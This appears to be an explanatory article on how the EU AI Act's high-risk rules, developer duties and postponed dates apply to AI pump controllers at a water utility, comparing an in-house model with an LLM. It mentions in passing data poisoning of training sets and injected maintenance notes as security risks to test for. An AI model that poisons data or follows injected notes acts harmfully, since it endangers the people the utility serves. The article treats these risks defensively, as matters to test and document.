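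Before a system is used, its provider must assess the risks, show that the training and test data meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the system in use. These requirements resemble the steps of learning assurance in aviation, and they are the same for a task-specific model and an LLM.

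The EU AI Act differs greatly from aviation in who checks the evidence. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor. A company that provides an AI system for pump control assesses itself, and a national authority can inspect the documents later. Self-assessment saves time and money, but a poor safety argument may not get its first independent review until after an accident.

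The 2026 amendments distinguish between the technologies in one place, the competence codes for outside assessors. There are separate codes for ordinary machine learning, for generative and general-purpose AI, and for emerging types including agents. An assessor qualified for one does not automatically qualify for the others. The codes currently have no effect on critical infrastructure systems that need no outside assessor.

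### What the model's developer owes

An operator that builds on an LLM can't produce all this evidence alone, so the Act also places duties on the LLM's developer. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document a model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. The summary can show the main sources of the text, but nobody could use it to search for 250 poisoned documents.

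Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies when a system changes hands or purpose. If a utility uses a general-purpose system, such as a commercial chatbot, in a way that makes it high-risk, the utility becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council have now specified that the original provider must give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing.

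The original provider does not have to supply any of this evidence if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. That is reasonable for a company that never meant its product to run pumps, but a utility that ignores the sentence takes on all the duties for the high-risk system and loses its right to the evidence.

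A company that supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Publishers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how this would work for a utility that downloads an open-weight model, since it would normally accept a standard licence without any contact with the developer.

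The July amendments also allow fines for companies that break these cooperation rules, but the rules apply to critical infrastructure only from December 2027. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most breaches by operators as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise AI systems in critical infrastructure, even if one company developed both the model and the system. If a pump controller failed because of a flaw in its base model, the AI Office and the national authority would have to work together to trace the cause.

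### The dates now in force

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
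| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU product law already covers |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for a public authority. This exemption favours task-specific models. A utility could install a small pump model in November 2027, leave it unchanged for ten years and never have to produce the evidence. If it installed an LLM at the same time, the developer might withdraw that model within a year or two, and replacing it could well count as a significant change. The exemption also gives the owner of a task-specific model a reason not to retrain it, even if the network has changed and the model has become less accurate.

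### A water utility with two possible pump controllers

Suppose a European government has identified a city's water utility as critical. The utility has to keep the pressure in its mains between 3 and 6 bar, because too much pressure can burst a pipe and too little can let dirty groundwater in through cracks. It wants AI to set the pump speeds, and no other device enforces the pressure limits. A failure could endanger people's health, so the AI system is a safety component and high-risk.

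The first option is a small model that the utility trains on three years of its own readings. It receives pressures, flows and tank levels and returns a pump speed. The second is an LLM that the utility accesses through an API. It receives the same readings along with maintenance notes and weather warnings, and sets the pump speed using a software tool. The utility is the provider in both cases.

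| Evidence | Own trained model | LLM from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Utility | Utility, using the developer's list of known failures |
| Quality of the data | Utility, from its own records | Utility for its test data and any fine-tuning data; developer for pretraining |
| Technical documentation | Utility | Utility for the whole system; developer for the model |
| Accuracy | Utility, on past readings and in a simulator | Utility, with the exact prompt, tools and model version |
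| Security | Utility tests false readings and checks its training data for poisoning | Utility tests false readings and injected notes; developer reports its own attack tests |
| Human oversight | Utility | Utility |
| Monitoring in use | Utility | Utility, with notice from the developer before the model changes |

With the trained model, the utility is responsible for all the work and is able to do it. It can count how many of its readings come from heatwaves or from nights when firefighters drew water, and collect or simulate more where there are too few. The main difficulty may be expertise, since a small utility may have nobody who knows how to test a model against false readings.

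If the utility uses the LLM, it can get help from a developer with far more security staff, but it may be unable to meet the Act's requirement that a high-risk system have suitable training data (second row of the table). The amendments have no special rule for a utility that only wrote a prompt. A regulator might accept the developer's documentation together with thorough tests of the finished system, but a stricter one might ask for evidence about the pretraining data, which the utility doesn't have and the developer may refuse to share.

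The utility could instead buy a finished controller that a vendor sells for this purpose. The vendor would then be the provider and would have to assemble the evidence, including whatever it needed from the LLM's developer. The utility would still have to follow the vendor's instructions and oversee the system. Asking for the vendor's test results before signing would be sensible.

The utility could also redesign the system. The LLM could run in the business network, receive plant data through a one-way link and propose a pumping plan for the next day. An operator would enter the plan, and a conventional controller with its own pressure gauge would override any setting that pushed mains pressure outside 3 to 6 bar. A bad plan could still waste electricity. This design would follow the agencies' advice that an LLM should not make safety decisions. It might also take the LLM out of the high-risk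 class, because under the Commission's draft a provider should take into account a backup that could prevent the harm. The utility would then have to show that the conventional controller and its gauge work, which engineers have long known how to do.
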